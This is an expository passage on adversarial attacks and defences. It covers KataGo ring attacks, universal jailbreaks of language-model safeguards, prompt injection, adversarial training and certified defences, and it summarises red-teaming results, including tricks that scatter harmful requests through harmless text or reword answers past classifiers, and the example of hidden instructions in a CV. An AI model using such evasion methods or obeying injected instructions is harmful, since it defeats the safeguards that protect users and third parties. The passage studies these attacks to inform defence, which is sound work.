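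In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he started each game with a two-stone advantage, and that many experts would have considered even one win a success. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying that nobody can currently beat such a program in an even game. It describes his deciding win as a solid territorial game, with no sign of a ring attack. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing well. Pelrine had given KataGo a nine-stone advantage and still won with the ring attack, though against an older, unrepaired version.

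AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports that the KataGo project has since released a transformer network whose analysis is significantly stronger at about the same speed. There appears to be no published test of this network against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect the transformer design alone to resist them, though their transformer was much weaker and had never trained on hand-made ring positions.

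## Universal attacks on language-model safeguards, and how long repairs have held

The companies that run large language models are in much the same position as KataGo's maintainer. They train a model to refuse certain requests, somebody finds a way around the refusals, and they train it again. These models can give dangerous help, which a Go program can't, so companies and governments have paid people to attack the safeguards and record how long the attacks take.

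### Refusing as a recognition task

A language model's safeguards are pattern-recognition systems, because they have to separate requests the model should refuse from those it should answer. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and the safeguard has little except the text to tell them apart. The model learns some safeguards in training, while others are separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Either kind can fail by helping the poisoner or by turning the parent away.

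A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer past the safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it reliably does this for the vast majority of requests in some domain, such as chemical weapons. Such a jailbreak works across requests, but it may not work on another company's model. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because an amateur attempting something dangerous needs correct answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

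In 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety found text that made language models comply with many different harmful requests, according to the university's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The team optimised the text automatically on openly available models, and it also worked on closed commercial ones. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, gave success rates of 66% on PaLM-2, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude-2. The low figure could mean that Claude-2 had better safeguards or just that it was less similar to the open models used to develop the attack, which would not have protected it from an attack built for it directly.

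### Classifiers trained on generated examples

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added two classifiers to a model that already had safety training. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are language models retrained for this one job.

The training examples come from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software then translates them, rephrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates further attacks. The team also adds a lot of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate a new training set.

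The output classifier can't wait for the end of an answer, because users read it as it appears. It therefore estimates after every token whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If $y$ is the correct verdict on the whole answer and $t_1,\dots,t_T$ are its tokens, the main part of the training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log \Pr(y\mid t_1,\dots,t_k),$$

which rewards the classifier for reaching the right verdict early. As training goes on, the team gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one estimate above the threshold ends the answer for good.

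To test a prototype, they ran a red-teaming programme, in which people attack a system with the owner's permission. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants knew how the system was built. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got six answers across all their reports.

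Many of the better results exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or produced answers so long that some of the expected terms were bound to appear. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and a mistake in the surrounding software then let through up to 128 more tokens.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a process. If he gets one for each step 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, his chance of getting them for all of ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps succeed or fail together, and his chance may be close to 100%.

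The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. This is a serious drawback, because a system can block any attack if it refuses enough harmless requests as well.

The team then used a smaller model to build a version of the classifiers that needed less computing, to guard against questions about chemical weapons. In tests on a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to produce answers.

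But that test used a fixed collection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many defences that had looked strong on fixed test sets failed against adaptive attackers.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break its classifiers. According to results it added to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Four participants got through all eight questions in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have had to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have retrained them and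 investigated suspicious users.

There were too few successful attacks to show that cutting the refusals weakened the system. Nobody broke the prototype in 4,720 hours, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as one success in about 1,600 hours. The public's rate against the version with fewer refusals was lower than that, at one success in 3,700 hours.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked Anthropic's earlier design again and found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to word its answer so that a classifier given only the answer would not flag it. Both tricks make the model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such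 attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

They replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that judges the question and answer together. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers, so they added a smaller model that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic.

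In the final version a probe does the screening. A probe is a linear classifier, like the one in the dog example, but its inputs are the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds up the two scores,

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

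and blocks the answer if $z$ is too high. Combining them helps because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two external classifiers agree with each other more.

The table gives the results of human red-teaming. A serious weakness is an attack that gets answers with at least half the usual detail to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak does so for all eight.

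| System | Red-teaming queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Computing, relative to older pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

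The new design clearly uses far less computing, but its gain in robustness is less certain. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses on average, and there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck alone. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards partway through. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older pair had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the new design.

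The two-stage system's history is a more direct reason for caution. Its bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, but expert attackers outside the programme later found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Testing of the final version also found none, in 1,736 hours of attempts and with about a third as many queries as the two-stage system's programme.

### What the UK institute measured

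The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many companies' models before and after release, using its own specialists to attack them. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

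Universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, though. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find one for requests about biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes and the second over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The expert used an already published weakness on the first system but needed a new attack for the second, so the increase came partly from fixing a known weakness and partly from making new attacks take longer to develop.

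These are two systems in one of the best-defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the institute's team said that breaking safeguards took about 10 minutes in subjects where companies had invested less, and gave a range of about 30 minutes to five hours across providers. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and in one set of models, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. Models whose parameters anyone can download are the most vulnerable, because a user can cheaply train the refusals away or switch off the extra classifiers, and the developer can't fix other people's copies.

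AISI's seven hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's programmes measure different things. Anthropic's totals include the time of everyone who failed, while AISI's figure is the working time of a specialist who succeeded. Suppose 100 people each spend 30 hours attacking a system and one of them succeeds. The organiser can truthfully report either one success in 3,000 hours or a break after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues also report the time spent on successful attacks, which is much closer to AISI's figure. The four universal jailbreaks against the older pair took 27 hours each on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100.

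The figures from 2026 don't continue the steep rise of the first comparison, although they mostly concern hacking rather than biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes targeted red-teaming in both fields before the model's release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so no independent test confirms whether the repair worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also puts the time at about six hours, and explains that the institute's red team passes on the problems it finds. AISI had announced in February that it could automatically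 generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make expert hours a less useful measure.

The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, reports that AISI again found universal jailbreaks for hacking, this time in every round of testing before launch. Some took hours to find, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

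Later that summer, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's findings, because a system can withstand a test with a limited budget and still be broken by a specialist team, and OpenAI had blocked some attacks between the two tests. The gap between companies is large, and an attacker can choose the weakest model that is capable of the task.

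A successful jailbreak also gives an attacker more than it used to. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI switched off the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and set them to take over a well-protected simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run, and a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The network had no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, an expert who spends a day on a jailbreak gains more by unlocking a model like this than by unlocking a 2023 chatbot. Making attacks harder therefore reduces the danger only if the effort they require rises faster than the value of what the safeguards protect.

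### Could anyone close the hole for good?

The strongest doubts about repair concern a related attack called prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer, but in the more troubling form of prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into material that the model will process for somebody else. The printed signs that made a robot car drive on are one example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him.

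Programmers recognise the pattern from SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can make the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. This is a complete repair, because an attacker can't get around it by rewording the attack or by knowing about the fix.

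David C argues that a language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. A developer's instructions and an applicant's CV, for example, enter as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize their instructions, but the underlying technology doesn't enforce that distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. He considers filters for known phrases weak because an attacker can keep rephrasing. He advises developers to limit what the model can do, and not to use one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

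In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan similarly argue that companies can block particular attacks once they know them, but that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. They write that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science". At one point they call the problem unsolvable, but elsewhere they say more cautiously that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

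Neither piece contains measurements. David C argues convincingly from how the models work that there is no equivalent of the parameterised query, but this doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed. Schneier and Raghavan's main example counts somewhat against the idea that one shared channel is fatal. A worker at a drive-through restaurant hears the order and a demand for the contents of the till through the same window, and practically never hands over the money, because he judges who is speaking and what is normal in his job. People sometimes misjudge. Schneier and Raghavan also describe a caller who posed as a policeman and talked restaurant managers into strip-searching employees. So a shared channel rules out a guarantee, but a system with one could still resist attacks far better than current models do. It is not yet known whether training can produce the judgement this would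 require.

Defenders have some measurements of progress, such as AISI's rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours and Anthropic's falling rate of serious weaknesses. But these figures are for jailbreaks, mostly in subjects where a classifier can look for forbidden content. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are harmful whoever asks for them. In prompt injection, the harm can depend on who gave the instruction. "Forward this message to my accountant" is legitimate from the owner of a mailbox but an attack when it arrives in an email from somebody else. A classifier would have to work out whose instruction it is, which may not be possible from the words alone. AISI suspects that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend. Hacking seems to be one of the harder subjects, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The success against biological misuse is therefore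 good evidence that developers can make a narrow class of attacks harder, but poor evidence about prompt injection.

The two camps also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust, and David C recommends measures that only make attacks harder. They differ over how much the remaining risk matters in a given product. David C fears that developers will build language models into most software before they consider that question. This happened with SQL injection, which became rare on websites only after a decade of break-ins, even though programmers could prevent it completely.

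## Repairing the model: training against attacks, guarantees, and limits in principle

Recognisers have no remedy yet as complete as the parameterised query is for SQL injection. Researchers have mostly tried to approach one by training models on attacks, or by building models whose answers provably don't change when the input is altered by no more than a stated amount. Others have argued that a full repair is mathematically impossible. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which the field has studied most.

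### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower its average loss $L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error, and training then reduces the error on the altered picture.

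Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a budget of $8/255$, meaning that an attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A training step starts by randomly changing each picture in a batch. The program then computes how the loss depends on every pixel value and moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the limit. It repeats this ten times. A value of 120 that the random change raised to 123 might go to 125, then 127, then 128, where the limit stops it. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to label these altered pictures correctly. Because this changes the model, the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

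For the linear dog classifier, the best attack lowers the score for the correct answer by $\varepsilon$ for each unit of weight. Suppose that one input value is on average $\eta$ higher in pictures with dogs and $\eta$ lower in the others. Each unit of weight on that value raises the score for the correct answer by $\eta$ on average. If $\eta$ is less than $\varepsilon$, adversarial training tends to push that weight to zero. The model becomes harder to fool partly because it ignores real information about dogs.

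Adversarial training also needs a great deal of data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting" in a small network, whose accuracy on attacked test pictures peaked soon after the hundredth pass through the training data and then fell. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million pictures, most of them generated by other networks.

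Training with the formula protects a model only against the changes that the inner maximum covers. KataGo's developers used the same principle to train it against ring attacks, but there is no similarly small limit on the rings an opponent can build.

### One perturbation for all the pictures

By 2020 two teams had found cheap ways to train against universal perturbations in particular. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, moved the maximum outside the average:

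$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Their program keeps one $\delta$ throughout training. It updates the parameters and $\delta$ once each per batch, so the attack adapts to the changing model without being recomputed from scratch. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster version uses one gradient computation for both updates and takes only slightly longer than ordinary training.

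The team then attacked each finished model with a new universal perturbation, built with white-box access to that model. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step attack on each picture | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Seven-step attack on each picture | 87.3% | 86.1% |
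| One shared perturbation | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One shared perturbation, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, the method raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an old network, from 3.9% to 42.0% under attack, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. Rerunning the attack on the repaired network achieved little, whereas reruns defeated every repair of KataGo. However, the new perturbations stayed within the size limit used in training, and nobody in this study tried an adversarial patch.

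In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen split each batch of pictures into groups, computed one perturbation for each group, and trained the model on the perturbed pictures. This is a compromise between computing a perturbation for each picture and computing one for all of them. They measured robustness as the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made a model misclassify 75% of pictures.

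On CIFAR-10, with groups of 64, the change an attacker needed rose from 14.9 steps to 44.1, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. On 200 ImageNet categories, it rose from 8.4 steps to 25.6, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. They also hardened a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Making the network report a chosen false scene took a change of 19.9 steps before hardening and 111.7 after. A better attack might need a smaller change. A change of 44 steps is easy to see, which deters an attacker who has to hide it in a file but not necessarily one who can stick a patterned film on a lens.

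A shared perturbation is easier to resist because it restricts the attacker, who could otherwise choose a separate change for each picture. How much this weakens the attack depends on how similar the gradients are at different pictures. If any two gradients have a cosine of $c$ and there are many pictures, the best single direction has a cosine of about $\sqrt{c}$ with each gradient. At $c=0.3$, a small shared perturbation does 55% as much damage as a tailored one of the same length. At $c=0.01$ it does 10%, so it must be ten times as long to do the same damage. To resist shared perturbations, the defender only has to remove what the gradients have in common, even if each picture keeps weaknesses of its own.

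Mummadi and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows the picture can erase things in it, such as the edge of a windowsill, whereas a universal perturbation can only add patterns. Training against added patterns gives less protection against erasure. In the street-scene network, ordinary adversarial training roughly quadrupled the change needed to fool it on a known picture, while shared adversarial training only about doubled it.

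### Where the benchmarks stand

RobustBench is a public ranking of hardened image classifiers. It reports each model's robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly under attack. The test uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that computes a new perturbation for each picture. Ordinary models have a robust accuracy close to zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model on each benchmark as of July 2026.

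| Benchmark | Budget | Robust accuracy | Its accuracy on ordinary pictures | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $8/255$ | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | $8/255$ | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | $4/255$ | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The attacker gets half the usual budget on ImageNet, so the 62% there is less impressive than it looks beside the CIFAR figures. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, holds all four records, and the ranking contains no newer model.

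The last two columns overstate how much accuracy is lost to hardening, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. On ImageNet, the hardened models were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. A loss of 8.5 points is still large for a company whose customers rarely face an attack.

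Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing would close the gap. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula to the loss,

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the collection grow, but $E$ remains. (The full version also includes the quality of the artificial pictures.) The formula helped them choose a better balance between $N$ and $D$, and their best model reached 73.7%, compared with a previous record of about 71%. But it also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

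That is close to a billion times the computing they spent on their largest models, and an extrapolation that far can easily be wrong. The extrapolation also assumes the same training method. MeanSparse added another 1.6 points later that year by changing how a finished network handles its features. The exact figure is less certain than the practical conclusion that more of the same training won't solve even this small problem.

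Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked pictures rather than the model. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They classed 727 as invalid because people could no longer see the labelled object or clearly saw something else, such as a different animal. By the usual definition, a picture that also fools people isn't an adversarial example. Without these pictures, robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. The panel was small, but the finding suggests that a budget of $8/255$ can sometimes change what people see in pictures only 32 pixels wide.

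### Why so many repairs failed when retested

The models in the ranking are those that held up under testing. Many other published defences seemed to work just as well until somebody tested them properly. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many of them, described one that had appeared at a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. When Carlini ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, whereas a working attack would have lowered it.

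The attack improved the model, so it was clearly doing something wrong. It followed the gradient in the direction that should have raised the loss, so Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The defence had only made the gradient misleading for anyone who used it in the normal way, without moving the decision boundaries away from the pictures.

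A simpler example shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose any two-label classifier with a score $s$ reports its confidence as $1/(1+e^{-1000s})$. At $s=1$, a computer rounds this to exactly 1 and the gradient of the confidence is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the picture unchanged and fails. The factor of 1,000 doesn't change the label of any picture, so every old adversarial example still works. An attacker who notices the factor can remove it and continue as usual.

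Training on weak attacks can have a similar effect. Shafahi and colleagues note that training on one-step attacks can leave very small gradients around the original pictures, and such models resist one-step attacks but fail against multi-step ones. That probably explains much of the difference between 51.0% and 86.1% in their table.

Carlini finds this record worrying because image classifiers ought to be easy to test. People have to search for flaws in ordinary software, but they can attack a classifier with the same method that trained it, adjusting the picture instead of the parameters. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence of this kind works. Yet the field produced about 9,000 papers in ten years and made little progress on the basic problem. He thinks the problem will be worse for language models, because nobody can write down a formula for "gives dangerous instructions",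 and text changes in whole words, which rules out small steps along a gradient. Tests of the classifiers that guard chat models have so far had to rely on people trying to break them.

He also concedes that the researchers may have chosen too hard a problem by letting the attacker see the entire model and change any pixel. A defence that fails this test might still stop the attackers a particular product will face. But its inventors would have to show this by testing it against such attackers, and a test that uses an attack with the wrong sign is not evidence that the defence works.

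### Hardened components that fail together

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company that can't fully repair its model can at least expect its defence to withstand attacks that break everybody else's. (They are not the groups of the same name that studied road signs and KataGo.) They looked first at purifiers, programs that clean a picture before the classifier sees it. Some blur or compress the picture. Others add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures from noise step by step.

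The team chose 500 ImageNet-style pictures that every system labelled correctly and allowed changes of up to $4/255$. They first attacked the classifier as if it had no purifier. Then they attacked the classifier together with a simple diffusion purifier and tried the resulting pictures, unchanged, on eight other purifiers. The table shows the attack success rate for five of those eight purifiers.

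| Purifier | Attack that ignores purifiers | Attack built through one purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 91.2% |

Across all eight purifiers, the average success rate rose from 16% to 79%. (The paper's average of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier.) Each purifier looks strong against the first attack, but a single attack that succeeds on a stand-in defeats most of them. The method takes 2.3 minutes per picture and makes a new perturbation each time, so it doesn't produce a universal perturbation. Still, an altered picture that gets past one public purifier has a good chance of getting past a private one.

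The subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is stronger than the rest of the results support. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, perturbations built on one model fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. White-box attacks succeeded in only 14% to 42% of cases, so transfer worked roughly a fifth as often. The purifier tests also favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the classifier that all the systems used behind the purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier alone doesn't make an attack transfer. When they built the attack through a blurring filter instead, it got past most of the diffusion purifiers less than 17% of the time.

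Shared weaknesses were clearer in image encoders for vision-language models. A direct attack on SimCLIP, a hardened encoder, changed 12.8% of the answers to wrong ones. An attack built on FARE, another hardened encoder, changed 11.6% when used against SimCLIP. Few attacks worked, but most that did worked on both encoders. Attacks built on an unhardened encoder hardly affected either.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that hardening makes a model ignore most small details and rely on the parts of a picture that show the object. Two hardened models therefore tend to rely on the same parts, so an attack that disturbs those parts can work against both. If that is right, improving individual models could make class breaks rarer but let each one affect more models. The 5.8% suggests that this hasn't happened to adversarially trained classifiers, at least against a simple attack on one surrogate.

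### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, so someone may always find a better attack. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made mathematically rigorous in 2019, gives provable, or "certified", robustness. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one that adds random noise to a picture many times, labels each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

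Suppose that the original classifier labels a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies "dog", with $p$ above one half. Then the smoothed classifier answers "dog" for every altered picture whose $\ell_2$ distance from the first is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation.

The proof asks how bad the original classifier could possibly be. If an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that answer "dog" on a share $p$ of the first cloud, the one that loses the most in the move has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. It is a linear classifier, the easiest kind to push over a boundary. For that classifier, the share of copies labelled "dog" falls to

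$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$. Any other classifier does at least as well. Since the proof doesn't mention how the attacker finds $\delta$, it covers adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. An attacker could use all of this to change a single pixel value by 163 steps out of 255. If he spreads it evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each can change by less than half a step. The universal perturbations of 2016 could change every value by 10 steps, and a change of that size has length

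$$\frac{10}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 15.2,$$

about 24 times the guaranteed radius.

Adding more noise doesn't make the certified radius large enough. In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If he samples 100,000 noisy copies and the classifier labels every one "dog", he can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.8\sigma$. To certify a radius of 15.2, he would need $\sigma$ to be about 4, or four times the distance from black to white, and no classifier can recognise a dog through that much noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's best-known result on ImageNet was a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

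A smoothed classifier may resist changes far larger than the guaranteed radius, because the guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible classifier, which real attacks seldom face. Beyond the radius, however, its owner has to rely on tests again, and most universal perturbations exceed it.

### Guarantees against an adversarial patch

A certified radius doesn't protect against an adversarial patch, because the patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. Covering the patch removes the attack completely, but the defender doesn't know where it is.

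PatchCleanser, a defence that Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, defends against adversarial patches with two rounds of masking. It uses a set of grey rectangles, large and numerous enough that at least one hides the patch wherever the attacker puts it. In the first round, the classifier labels the picture once with each mask. If the labels all agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the double-masked pictures for one of those first masks get the same minority label that it gave, the defence returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

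The guarantee holds for any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when there is no attack. One mask, $M$, hides the adversarial patch. With $M$ in place, the attacker has no influence on the picture, so the label is correct with $M$ alone or with any second mask added. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks is $M$, which restores the correct label and breaks the agreement. So the correct label either was in the minority and passes, or was in the majority and wins by default. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs to check for each picture, but the defender needs to check them only when certifying a picture, not every time he labels one.

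On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the picture, about 32 by 32 pixels. This guarantee is far more useful than the one from smoothing, because adversarial patches of that size work. It covers any pattern on the patch, including universal ones that transfer between models.

The guarantee depends on the patch's size, however. A billboard beside the road can fill much more than 2% of a camera's view, and defending against a larger patch requires a larger mask, which hides more of the object. The guarantee also fails if an attacker puts up two patches and the defender planned for only one. Even when it holds, it ensures only that the area covered by the patch won't change the label, so it can't help a model that correctly reads a sign with false instructions on it.

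### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

All the repairs so far lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and some researchers think this loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, as showing that the trade-off is inherent. Its argument uses a toy model with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. One input value, the reliable feature, equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The input also has many weak features, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an average of $\eta$ times the correct label.

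Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.03$. Each is nearly useless on its own, but their average has a spread of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each value by $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, but can barely affect the reliable feature, which would have to move by 2.

| Classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
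|---|---|---|
| The reliable feature | 95% | 95% |
| The average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

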